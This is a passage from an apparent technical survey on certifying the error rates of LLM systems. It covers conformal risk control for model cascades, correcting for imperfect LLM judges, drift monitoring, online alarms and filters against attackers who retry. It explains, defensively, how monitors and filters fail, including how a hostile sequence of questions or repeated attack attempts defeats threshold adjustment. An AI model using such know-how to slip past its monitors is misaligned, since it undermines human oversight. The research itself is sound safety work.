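One remedy is to calibrate the whole pipeline as a single intervention, as with the retry loop, so that the judge labels only what the customer would see. Learn then Test can certify any combination of settings this way, and overlapping errors need no special treatment because the final failures already reflect them. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. Five prompts, four steering strengths and five thresholds make 100 settings, and with a Bonferroni correction, 300 tests without a failure give a bound of 2.5 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for a single setting. Changing any part also requires a new test, and a failed test doesn't show which part to fix.

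The other remedy gives each stage a share of the permitted error. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does this for a system that looks up documents before it answers. An overall limit of 10 percent might be split into 4 percent for failing to find the right document and 6 percent for failing to answer correctly from it. Choosing the split on separate data made the sets of answers 16 percent smaller on average than those from a simpler version.

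*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) compared the two remedies on a pipeline that finds names in news articles, links them to database entries and sorts them into types. The target was for all three steps to succeed at least 90 percent of the time. Calibrating each step separately at 90 percent gave 86.5 percent overall, and splitting the error budget equally among the steps gave 93.4 percent. The whole-pipeline method gave 96.4 percent. It takes the worst of the three steps' scores for each calibration case and sets one threshold on those scores, since all three steps pass exactly when the worst one does. But with a target of 80 percent, it reached only 76.6 percent while the split budget reached 88.7 percent, so it is not better in general. In a planning problem without language models, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) found that separate budgets were slightly more cautious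 than joint calibration but could be adjusted from step to step.

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) falls between the two approaches. It sets the thresholds of several filters in order, each with its own limit. The pharmacy might allow its first filter to decline at most 2 percent of answers and its second to add a warning to at most 5 percent. The method sets the first threshold, then sets the second using only the calibration answers that passed the first filter. This calibrates the second filter on the kind of answers it will receive, and avoids a correction for every combination of thresholds. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, and in this example it limits how often the filters act, not how many violations they miss.

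For a small operator, calibrating the whole pipeline is usually better because it directly measures what customers receive. Separate error budgets for each stage are more useful when different teams maintain the stages and need to know whose stage is failing.

### Compositional Conformal Risk Control

A method from November 2026 makes the error budgets of separate stages add up exactly. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and passes the question to a more expensive one if its confidence is too low.

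CompCRC measures each stage's errors as a share of all the questions that enter the cascade. Suppose 100 questions enter, and the second model accepts 10 of them and gets 2 wrong. Its error rate among accepted answers is 20 percent, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the risk of the whole system. Because each question is accepted by at most one model, these contributions add up to exactly the share of all questions that receive a wrong accepted answer. Adding the stages' error rates among accepted answers would not give that share.

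1. The operator sets a total budget α. On construction data, the software tries several ways of dividing it among the stages and finds confidence thresholds that fit each division.
2. It freezes these candidates and uses separate data to pick the one with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy.
3. It runs the complete cascade on fresh certification questions. A stage with m wrong accepted answers among n questions passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is at most its budget.
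4. If every stage passes, the cascade goes into use. Otherwise the operator falls back on a policy chosen beforehand.

Each stage is tested with the earlier stages running, so the test uses the kind of questions the stage will receive in use. The proof holds even if the models' errors are correlated, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of three small open models, with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters, on MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). They compared CompCRC with a version that certifies only the total, at α = 0.45. They report costs relative to a simple routing rule.

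| Dataset | Accuracy, total only | Accuracy, CompCRC | Accuracy, middle model alone | Cost, total only | Cost, CompCRC | Cost, middle model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 82.0% | 83.3% | 85.0% | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 74.7% | 75.3% | 86.7% | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 63.0% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 1.59 | 1.11 | 1.07 |

CompCRC also lowered the share of wrong accepted answers by 1.3, 1.7 and 2.0 percentage points, or four, five and six of the 300 test questions in each dataset. The 30 percent cost saving on HellaSwag is more substantial. But the middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than the cascade on all three datasets, so an operator with these models would do better without a cascade.

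A budget of 0.45 allows a system to accept wrong answers to up to 45 of every 100 questions, far too many for any safety use. Sun and colleagues chose it for the comparison because both methods passed at that level on every dataset. The smallest budgets at which CompCRC passed were 0.35, 0.30 and 0.40. These budgets are high largely because weak models were answering hard questions, and a system that made fewer errors could pass with a smaller one.

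The stage checks did show where the cascade fell short. On GSM8K with a budget of 0.25, the three models' contributions totalled only 0.18, but the whole cascade failed because the third model had 11 wrong accepted answers and its share allowed 10. On MMLU, the total error was about 40 percent on the certification questions and 17 percent on the test questions. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the two sets were probably not exchangeable. The difference happened to be in the safe direction, since the error was lower on the test questions.

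CompCRC's guarantee has two gaps that matter for safety. If no model is confident enough, the cascade returns the most confident answer anyway, and CompCRC counts that answer as harmless even if it is wrong. This happened for only three test questions, but a pharmacy should treat the fallback as another stage with its own risk limit. The guarantee is also an average over certification attempts, with each failed attempt counted as zero risk, so it does not bound the risk of a cascade that has passed. An operator who wants 95 percent confidence can instead use a Clopper–Pearson bound for each stage. If a total limit of 1 percent is divided equally among three stages, this takes 1,227 questions with no wrong accepted answers, and the same questions can be used for every stage. Certifying only the total takes 299 questions.

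### Switching between a helpful and a cautious model

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses a calibrated threshold to decide when one model, called the Primary, should hand over to a second model or a person, called the Guardian. The Primary may be more helpful or cheaper, while the Guardian is more cautious or accurate.

The Primary scores every available answer, and the software keeps those within λ of the top score. If the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, a λ of 0.2 keeps only the first answer, and the system returns it. A λ of 0.4 keeps the first two, and the Guardian chooses between them. Raising λ can only add answers to the set the Guardian chooses from, so the loss from leaving out its preferred answer never rises. Conformal risk control can therefore be used to set λ.

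The guarantee is relative to the Guardian, so if the Guardian is wrong 3 percent of the time and α is 5 percent, the combined system may be wrong up to 8 percent of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 nano was right 56 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 83 percent of the time. With α at 10 percent, the pair was right 77 percent of the time at about two-thirds of GPT-4.1's cost, and used GPT-4.1 for 62 percent of questions.

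Overman and Bayati also used 3,552 prompts, each with two replies, the more helpful of which was less safe. GPT-4.1 rated helpfulness, and the Guardian was a rule that picked the reply with the lower severity label. The average excess severity stayed within every limit they set, from 0.1 to 0.6 on a scale up to 3. The rule used the correct safety labels, which no deployed system has. The experiments also covered only choices from a fixed list, so the pharmacy could use the method to choose among approved replies but would need a new loss function for answers the assistant writes freely.

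## What if the judge that labels the errors is wrong?

Every certificate described so far bounds the error rate measured from the judge's labels. Suppose 10 percent of the pharmacy assistant's answers are violations, and the judge catches half of them and never flags an acceptable answer. It will flag about 100 of 2,000 test answers. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound for 100 failures in 2,000 tests is 5.9 percent at 95 percent confidence, so staff would certify a failure rate below 6 percent when the true rate is 10 percent. The failure probability δ does not account for the judge's mistakes. Nearly every sample would give a bound below the true rate, and a larger sample would move the bound closer to 5 percent.

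### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of violations it flags, and its specificity, t, is the share of acceptable answers it passes. If θ is the true violation rate, the apparent rate is

p = sθ + (1 − t)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

For the pharmacy this is 0.05/0.5, or 10 percent. Epidemiologists have long used the formula for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges. To estimate s and t, people have to label some of the answers that the judge labels.

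When violations are rare, most of the answers a judge flags are false alarms, and a small error in t can change the result greatly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a classifier that looked for similar pairs of items from different reviewers. In a labelled sample, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. A judge with these rates would flag 4.0 percent of the pharmacy's answers if 1 percent were violations, and 3.2 percent if none were. But 94 cases are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If the judge flagged 4.0 percent of answers, the corrected violation rate would be 2.4 percent with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, but practically zero with a false-alarm rate of 4 percent. With the measured rates, the formula gives a negative number when the judge flags less than 3.2 percent of answers,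 and the paper replaces such results with zero.

The formula also divides by s + t − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags answers at random. With J at 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the apparent rate becomes ten points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a judge that graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The pharmacy could make the same mistake if it measured its judge's error rates on an old model's answers and applied them to a new model.

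It is often better to ignore the judge and estimate the violation rate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when, and find that rare violations require a very accurate judge. If a judge has unlimited answers to label and is right 90 percent of the time on both violations and acceptable answers, the corrected estimate is more precise than the human labels alone only when the violation rate is between 17 and 83 percent. At a violation rate of 1 percent, the judge has to be right slightly more than 99 percent of the time. None of seven judges was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

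A corrected estimate is still only an estimate. Since p is at least sθ, θ is at most p/s, so one crude way to get a certificate is to divide an upper bound on p by a lower bound on s. Suppose people have collected a random sample of 100 violations, and the judge caught 50 of them. With δ split equally between the two bounds, p is at most 6.1 percent and s is at least 40 percent, so the pharmacy can certify a violation rate of at most about 15 percent. Collecting the sample is the hard part, because someone has to find the violations that the judge misses.

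### An audit of judges under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how judges perform in tests of whether attacks can make a model produce harmful answers. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. People rated more than 6,400 of the answers from 1 (refuses and explains why) to 5 (complies fully), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers to rate the rest, after the labellers had passed a quiz. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the labellers' ratings, they agreed on whether the answer was harmful in 95 percent of cases.

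The audit examines three ways such answers differ from those that developers use to validate judges. Attacks can distort a model's writing (attack shift), each model has its own style (model shift), and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others (data shift).

The four judges were right only slightly more often than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. One judge's accuracy on undisguised requests ranged from 45 percent for answers from Llama-3.1-8B to 58 percent for answers from a larger Gemma model. Moving the threshold for labelling an answer harmful would not have helped much, because the judges ranked the answers badly. On Llama's answers, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful answer above a harmless one only 48 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges did not solve the problem either, because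 on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong label.

These errors inflate reported attack success, because an attack usually counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers it produced. One attack tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will flag about ten out of 10,000, so an attack that never works will seem to succeed on almost every request. In one comparison, the random-variation attack had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful.

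The coin-flip figure does not apply to ordinary traffic, which consists mostly of easy cases. People rated only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The four judges are also older open models. The labellers counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work, so part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harm. Nobody rated the answers that StrongREJECT had passed, so the audit gives no estimate of how many harmful answers it missed, which is the more important number for a certificate.

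The effect of selection carries over to ordinary use. Models often miss the same cases, so a judge may well misjudge the violations that got past an output filter. The pharmacy should therefore measure its judge's accuracy on answers that have passed the pharmacy's filter.

### A few human labels and many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a small human-labelled sample with a large number of machine labels. Suppose the judge flags 5.0 percent of 10,000 answers as violations. People label another 500 answers, drawn at random from the same traffic, and find violations in 10.4 percent of them, but the judge flags only 5.2 percent. The judge's rate on this sample is 5.2 points too low, so the estimate for all traffic is 5.0 + 5.2, or 10.2 percent.

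*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that such estimates have valid confidence intervals whatever model supplies the predictions. A bad judge widens the interval but does not bias the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance formula for yes-or-no judges. By that formula, combining the pharmacy's 500 human labels with the judge's labels gives an estimate as precise as about 900 human labels would give alone. The paper also proves that, for large samples, this method has a lower variance than the correction from sensitivity and specificity.

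With a poor judge, however, the basic method can be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (machine rate on all traffic − machine rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the operator can choose the λ that gives the smallest variance.

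The saving depends heavily on how common violations are. The table applies the formulas to a judge that catches 87.1 percent of violations and passes 96.8 percent of acceptable answers, assuming the best λ and unlimited machine labels.

| True violation rate | Judge's apparent rate | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.4% | 73% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 62% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 3.3% | 2% |

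So the method saves the least where an operator needs the most labels. It also requires the labelled answers to come from the same population as the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the older correction stays valid even when the violation rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these two properties of the judge differently in its estimate, and can let them vary between kinds of output.

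The usual intervals for these estimates are approximations that assume a large sample. At a violation rate of 0.1 percent, 500 human-labelled answers will probably contain no violations, which makes the approximation worthless. *CELEUS* avoids the approximation by using the betting method. It fills in a machine's predicted loss for every unlabelled case and corrects the total as true labels arrive. Adding predictions from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters made evaluations of larger models 10 to 23 percent more efficient.

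### Escalating from weaker to stronger judges

Another remedy is to accept a judge's verdict only when it is likely to be right. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for judges that pick the better of two answers.

The judges form a cascade that starts with the cheapest model. Each judge has its own confidence threshold and passes the pair to the next judge if its confidence is too low. If no judge reaches its threshold, the system gives no verdict. To score its confidence, a model judges the pair up to five times, each time with example verdicts in its prompt that are meant to represent a different human rater. The score is the average probability of the winning verdict.

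Jung and colleagues set the thresholds with fixed-sequence testing and Clopper–Pearson bounds on about 500 human-labelled pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accepted verdicts agree with the human majority at least as often as the operator requires. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78 percent of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 85 percent agreement and δ set to 10 percent, the cascade met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data. It gave a verdict on 63 percent of pairs, and GPT-4 handled only 17.5 percent of those.

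The method needs changes before it can support a safety certificate. If 1 percent of answers are violations, a judge that never flags anything matches human labels 99 percent of the time, so the operator has to separately bound how often the judge misses violations. People also have to label the cases on which the system gives no verdict, because leaving those out of the failure count would remove the hardest answers from the test.

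### Calibrating machine ratings for the worst outputs

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a machine's ratings only to decide which answers to keep, and human ratings to measure the harm. For each calibration prompt, the model writes a set of candidate answers, and people rate all of them. The software keeps the candidates whose machine rating is below a cut-off, and the loss is the worst human rating among those. Raising the cut-off can only add answers, so the loss never falls as the cut-off rises. The operator then picks the highest cut-off for which an upper bound on the risk is within the target both there and at every lower cut-off. The risk can be the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst cases.

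The guarantee holds even if the machine and human ratings are unrelated. A bad rating model results in a low cut-off, so the system needs more attempts to produce an answer that passes. In an experiment with Llama 2 7B and 10,000 prompts, the risk stayed within the target, and the number of attempts fell as the two ratings agreed more closely.

In that experiment, a toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and a copy of it retrained on a biased sample supplied the machine ratings. Calibrating with real people would be expensive, since 6,000 prompts with up to 32 candidates each could need 192,000 human ratings. The main version's guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows very large, but two more cautious versions have guarantees that hold for any sample size.

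### Certifying a judge on its own training data

An operator who trains a judge normally holds back some labels to test it. With a PAC-Bayes bound, the operator can use the same labels for training and testing, because the bound adds a penalty for how much the judge could have memorised. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) start from an existing guard model and measure the penalty by the number of bits needed to record what training changed.

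The idea is close to a Bonferroni correction. If 80 bits describe the change, training can have produced at most 2⁸⁰ different judges, and each gets an equal share of δ. With Hoeffding's inequality, this correction would add about 19 percentage points to the measured error with 792 labels, but only 1 point with 300,000. Lamb and colleagues use a more refined bound that gives larger shares to shorter descriptions. They also shorten the descriptions. In one small adaptation of an 8-billion-parameter guard model, sharing one scaling number across all layers cut the description from 576 bits to 80.

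On BeaverTails, a dataset with about 300,000 labelled answers, the certified total error of five judges was between 16.9 and 22.6 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning gave judges whose measured error was 2 to 7 points lower, but describing them took hundreds of thousands of bits or more, and their error bound was a useless 100 percent. The compact method still gave bounds below 100 percent on a dataset with only 792 labels.

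A bound on a judge's total error also limits the violation rate, because the judge either flags a violation or makes an error by missing it. If the judge flags 5 percent of answers and its total error is at most 16.9 percent, at most 21.9 percent of answers are violations. That limit is too loose for the pharmacy, and the bound on total error does not separately limit missed violations. The certificate also assumes that the answering model, its settings and its users stay the same, which makes it hard for operators to keep monitoring with few labels.

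### When people disagree

All these remedies treat some human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or follow a fixed procedure to settle disputes, and Lamb and colleagues assume that every answer has one correct label. But real raters disagree. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts per pair, and on average 90 percent of raters sided with the majority on pairs the system judged, compared with 82 percent on pairs it declined to judge. So people are also divided on some of the cases a judge is uncertain about, and a stronger judge won't settle them.

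Adding raters can correct for carelessness but not for real disagreement. Suppose five pharmacists review 1,000 answers. All five object to 20 of them, and two of the five object to another 100, such as answers hinting that a customer could skip a tablet. If a majority decides, the violation rate is 2 percent. If the loss is the share of pharmacists who object, the average loss is 6 percent. If one objection is enough, the violation rate is 12 percent.

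Statistical methods can bound any of these rates, but the pharmacy has to choose which one to use. For a dose that could injure someone, one pharmacist's objection may be enough to count a violation, while a majority seems adequate for a matter of tone. The pharmacy has to settle the rule and the panel's members before anyone counts failures. Choosing the rule afterwards because it lets the assistant pass would invalidate the certificate, just as picking the best of 20 settings without a correction would.

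## Does a guarantee survive new users, attackers and model updates?

Suppose the pharmacists agree on a rule, label 300 answers and find no violations. The resulting bound of 1.0 percent relies on next month's cases being exchangeable with those 300, and ordinary events break that assumption. Hay fever season brings new topics, and a link from a Polish website brings customers who write in Polish. If the provider updates the model or an employee rewrites the system prompt, the same questions get different answers. Customers who get a refusal may also reword the question, so the filter's past decisions affect which requests come next.

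A change in a model's inputs can raise or lower its error rate. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts people's incomes, which had an error rate of 17.1 percent in California. The inputs from Washington, DC and from South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate was 14.9 percent in DC and 27.8 percent in South Dakota. Staff who monitor only the inputs therefore can't tell whether a certificate still holds.

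### When only the mix of questions changes

If customers start asking the same kinds of question in different proportions, the pharmacy can reweight its calibration cases. Suppose it calibrated in February and expects a very different mix of questions in July. The counts are invented.

| Topic | Calibration cases | Failures | Share in February | Share in July | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colds | 800 | 8 | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
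| Sunburn | 200 | 12 | 20% | 80% | 4 |

With 20 failures in 1,000 cases, the pharmacy could certify a failure rate below 3 percent in February. The July estimate weights each failure by its group's share of cases in July divided by that group's share in February. Eight of the failures have a weight of 0.25 and the other 12 have a weight of 4, which gives 8 × 0.25 + 12 × 4 = 50 failures per 1,000. The estimated failure rate for July is therefore 5 percent, so the February certificate no longer holds.

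To get a bound rather than just an estimate, Zollo and colleagues use the weights to select cases at random. In this example, they would keep every sunburn question and one cold question in 16. The roughly 250 remaining cases have the July mix, so the usual bounds apply. But the sample is a quarter of its original size, so Hoeffding's margin at 95 percent confidence doubles from 3.9 to 7.7 percentage points.

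Real questions don't come sorted into two groups, so Zollo and colleagues train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones and derive the weights from its output. They then loosen the bound to allow for errors in the weights. The new questions don't need labels. In one test, they used 40,000 scored chat queries to bound the median toxicity of answers to 38,961 different queries, which people had written to provoke harmful output. Ignoring the shift gave an upper bound of 0.00078, which failed because the measured median was slightly higher, at 0.00083. The reweighted bound of 0.0154 held, but it was nearly 19 times the measured median. A bound on the median doesn't limit how toxic the worst half of the answers can be.

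Reweighting assumes that the loss for a given question stays the same. If a manufacturer changes the recommended dose of a sunburn remedy, an answer that was right in February can be wrong by July. Suppose this raises the failure rate on sunburn questions from 6 to 10 percent. The true overall rate in July is then 8.2 percent, but the reweighted estimate is still 5 percent, and collecting more unlabelled questions won't reveal the gap. Reweighting also can't help with a language that has no calibration cases, or with a new model, whose losses may differ on every question.

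### Adjusting the threshold as errors arrive

An operator who soon learns which answers were wrong can keep moving the threshold. The best-known method is adaptive conformal inference. The system answers when its confidence score is at least λ. After a wrong answer, the software raises λ by γ × (1 − α), where γ is a step size, and after a correct answer or an abstention it lowers λ by γ × α. With α at 10 percent and γ at 0.01, λ rises by 0.009 after an error and falls by 0.001 otherwise, so nine good rounds cancel one error. Adding up the steps over T questions gives

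share of questions that got a wrong answer = α + (final λ − starting λ) / (γT)

If scores lie between 0 and 1, λ can't move by more than 1 in total. So after 10,000 questions, the share is within one percentage point of 10 percent, whatever the customers ask.

This is a fact of arithmetic, but it guarantees less than it appears to. The share is taken over all questions, including those the system declined, so the error rate among the answers it gives can be much higher. The share is also a long-run average, and a λ that starts at 0 needs 112 wrong answers in a row to reach 1. Once λ reaches the end of its range and can't move further, the identity no longer holds.

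### Sixteen transfers to new data

Kotte tested fixed and adjusted thresholds on much larger shifts, setting thresholds for six open models on one dataset and then testing the models on another. The shifts were from finding names in news articles to finding them in social media posts or Wikipedia, and from answering trivia questions to answering questions typed into Google. All 16 transfers had a target error rate of 10 percent among released answers.

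Fixed thresholds missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers, as did adjusted thresholds at each of seven step sizes. The only systems that met the target released almost nothing.

Kotte's experiment is weak evidence against adjusting thresholds in the usual way, because its update rule, as printed, lowers the threshold after an error. The system releases answers that score above the threshold, so an error makes it release more answers when it should release fewer. The reported results fit this reading. In eight of the 16 runs, the adjusted system declined at most about 10 percent of questions, although the average loss on its answers was between 0.43 and 0.73. With larger update steps, it declined fewer questions.

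Even a correct rule would have been of little use, because the models' error rates without abstention ranged from 40 to 84 percent on the new data. To reduce the error rate among answered questions to 10 percent, a system with a perfect confidence score would have to decline between 33 and 82 percent of questions, according to the formula for minimum abstention. The real scores were far from perfect, so the models would have had to decline more.

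Kotte also ran a monitor that receives the true loss of every answer, including those it withholds. For each threshold, it keeps an upper bound on the error rate that is valid at every moment, and it releases answers only at thresholds whose bound is within the target. The abstract reports that it certified none of the 16 transfers, and the results section reports that it exceeded the target on none, which is consistent with it releasing no answers. Refusing was right because the models were wrong about half the time or more. Where the target was within reach, the monitor released 65 to 97 percent of answers.

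An adversary can defeat adjustment by making the first released answer wrong. Kotte argues that this is because adjustment learns only from released answers, but the same attack works against the monitor with full feedback, which also has to release an answer before the verdict arrives. The advantage of full feedback is that an operator can learn how risky a threshold is without exposing customers to the errors.

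Adjustment did better when the data changed gradually. When Kotte split datasets in their original order, such as by publication date, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 cases and adjusted ones in 1. When hard cases became up to three times as common, the share of cases in which fixed thresholds missed the target rose from 8 to 56 percent, while for adjusted thresholds it stayed below 12 percent. Here too, some of the improvement may come from systems that had stopped answering. Under the update rule as printed, a system that abstains a lot keeps raising its threshold until it declines everything, which counts as meeting the target.

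### An alarm that staff can check at any time

Staff who look at the failure rate every morning will eventually see a bad week by chance. The betting method solves this problem, because its guarantee holds however often they look. To build an alarm, the pharmacy bets against the claim that each answer has at most a 5 percent chance of failing. It starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each labelled answer by

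1 + 2 × (loss − 0.05)

which is 0.9 for an acceptable answer and 2.9 for a violation. If the claim is true, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 5 percent, so the alarm goes off at 20. With a failure rate of 15 percent from the start, this takes about 50 labelled answers on average. With a rate of 10 percent it takes about 300.

This alarm reacts slowly after a long period with few failures. After 1,000 answers with a 2 percent failure rate, the pharmacy has practically no money left, and if the rate then jumps to 15 percent, the alarm takes about another 1,200 answers to go off. One remedy is to top the money up to one unit whenever it falls below that, but this weakens the guarantee. In Cao's analysis, the chance of a false alarm within m answers is at most m divided by the alarm level. Keeping that chance to at most 5 percent over 10,000 answers therefore requires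 an alarm level of 200,000 units. Even at that level, a jump in the failure rate to 15 percent would trigger the alarm within about 180 answers on average.

### Monitoring with few labels

If the pharmacy labels only one answer in 100, collecting those 180 labels takes 18,000 answers. It could save time by labelling every answer as soon as one label looks suspicious. But Cao proves that any rule based only on past labels still has a worst-case delay of roughly the time needed to gather evidence plus the usual gap between labels, which is about 100 answers here. Labelling more answers when the questions change can avoid that wait, but in Cao's tests, which did not involve language models, harmless shifts triggered requests for almost every label.

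Monitoring can also use machine labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that receives one case with a true label and 15 without at each step. A second model labels all 16, and the true label is used to correct for that model's bias, as in prediction-powered inference. The monitor computes a lower bound, valid at every step, on the average risk since launch. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original risk by more than a set tolerance.

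In a test on exam-style questions, a small model began receiving harder questions at step 200, and the average risk since launch crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model and a weight that adapted to how useful its labels were, the alarm came at about step 450. These savings of about 30 and 80 steps are modest, since even the earliest alarm came about 170 steps after the risk crossed the limit.

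Zhang and colleagues guarantee only a limit on false alarms, which they set at 25 percent in most of their experiments. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the labelling model. But the absence of an alarm does not guarantee that the risk is low, because the evidence may still be accumulating.

### Certifying thresholds while the system runs

An operator who wants permission to release answers, not just a warning, has to reverse the bet. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) does this for specialised models that an organisation keeps retraining on its own data. Its example is a hospital assistant whose contract allows at most 5 percent of released answers to fail an automatic check of doses and guidelines.

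1. The model answers each question five times, and the software uses the agreement between the answers as a confidence score.
2. For each of 15 thresholds, the software keeps a separate bet against the claim that releasing answers at that threshold is unsafe.
3. The automatic check runs on every answer. Each bet whose threshold would have released the answer gains money if it passed and loses money if it failed.
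4. A threshold becomes certified when its bet has made enough money. The amount includes a Bonferroni correction for the 15 thresholds.
5. The system uses the most permissive certified threshold for the next question and declines to answer if there is none.

The bets use only past results, so the model and its scores may change between rounds. At every moment, the guarantee limits the error rate among released answers to α plus a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. It requires that the failure rate never rise as the confidence score rises, and that the safe thresholds not drift too fast.

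In 480 simulated streams on eight sets of medical, legal, financial, mathematical and science questions, the running error rate never exceeded the target. At the targets highlighted for each set, from 5 to 25 percent, the system released between 29 and 72 percent of its answers. Khosravi and Huo also retrained models during use, in five combinations of model and task with targets of 15 to 40 percent. The error rate again never exceeded the target, and the system released at least half of the answers. However, they lengthened these streams with shuffled repeats, which spread out any change over time.

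They also tested the method on questions arranged in 16 deliberately difficult orders. It always met the target, but in 9 of the orders it released no answers, although the abstract claims it always avoids refusing everything. This may be the right outcome for a hospital, but the hospital should know that a hostile sequence of questions can stop the assistant from answering. The method also needs a check that is practical to run on every answer, and it inherits that check's errors.

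### Stopping an answer partway through

Some monitors check a single answer as the model writes it. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a verifier scores the text after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. People or a trusted model label a set of complete answers in advance, and the monitor needs no labels while it runs. To limit false alarms, the operator calibrates the threshold on safe answers, as with value filtering, using conformal risk control or a high-probability bound. Calibrating on unsafe answers would limit missed violations instead.

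Schirmer and colleagues compared this simple threshold with two monitors that run a sequential test on the same scores. On mathematics problems, the threshold caught wrong solutions about halfway through. The sequential tests often caught more of them, but later, and one exceeded its false-alarm limit at two settings. The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. A verifier trained to spot harm token by token caught nearly all harmful answers on one dataset, while Llama Guard caught fewer than 80 percent on another. Using the model's own token probabilities removes the need for a verifier, but at a false-alarm limit of 30 percent it caught only about half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90 percent with a verifier.

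This monitor can limit the damage from one bad answer, but its single threshold is valid only if new answers are exchangeable with the labelled ones. The operator has to recalibrate it after a shift.

### Attackers who try again

A filter's certificate bounds the miss rate per request, but an attacker can try many times. If the filter misses 5 percent of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the filter could miss at most 0.26 percent of attempts, and certifying that rate would take about 1,170 test attacks without a miss.

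Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same text again doesn't change a deterministic filter's verdict, but a person who learns from each refusal may get through sooner than the formula predicts.

Jawad and colleagues tested filter prompts for gpt-4o-mini against repeated attempts, counting an attack as successful if the filter allowed any of its attempts. The uncertified prompt from the optimiser MIPROv2 let through 80 percent of attacks within 40 attempts, and GEPA's prompt reached the same level within 100. The CRISP prompt with a 10 percent target let through at most 7 percent after 100 attempts. That prompt missed 2 percent of attacks on a single attempt, and would have let through 87 percent after 100 if the attempts were independent, so it evidently kept blocking most of the same attacks each time they were repeated.

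The CRISP prompt also blocked 42 percent of harmless documents, and a filter that strict leaves an attacker few ways through. The certificate does not explain the prompt's good result. Jawad and colleagues call the experiment a diagnostic and say their guarantee does not cover repeated attempts.

Online conformal methods offer a guarantee without assuming exchangeability. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) tests one on a classifier that sorts prompts into one safe category and 13 risk categories. For most prompts, the method returns a set of categories that should include the right one. For a random sample of about 5 percent, it obtains the true label instead and uses these labels to adjust the size of the sets.

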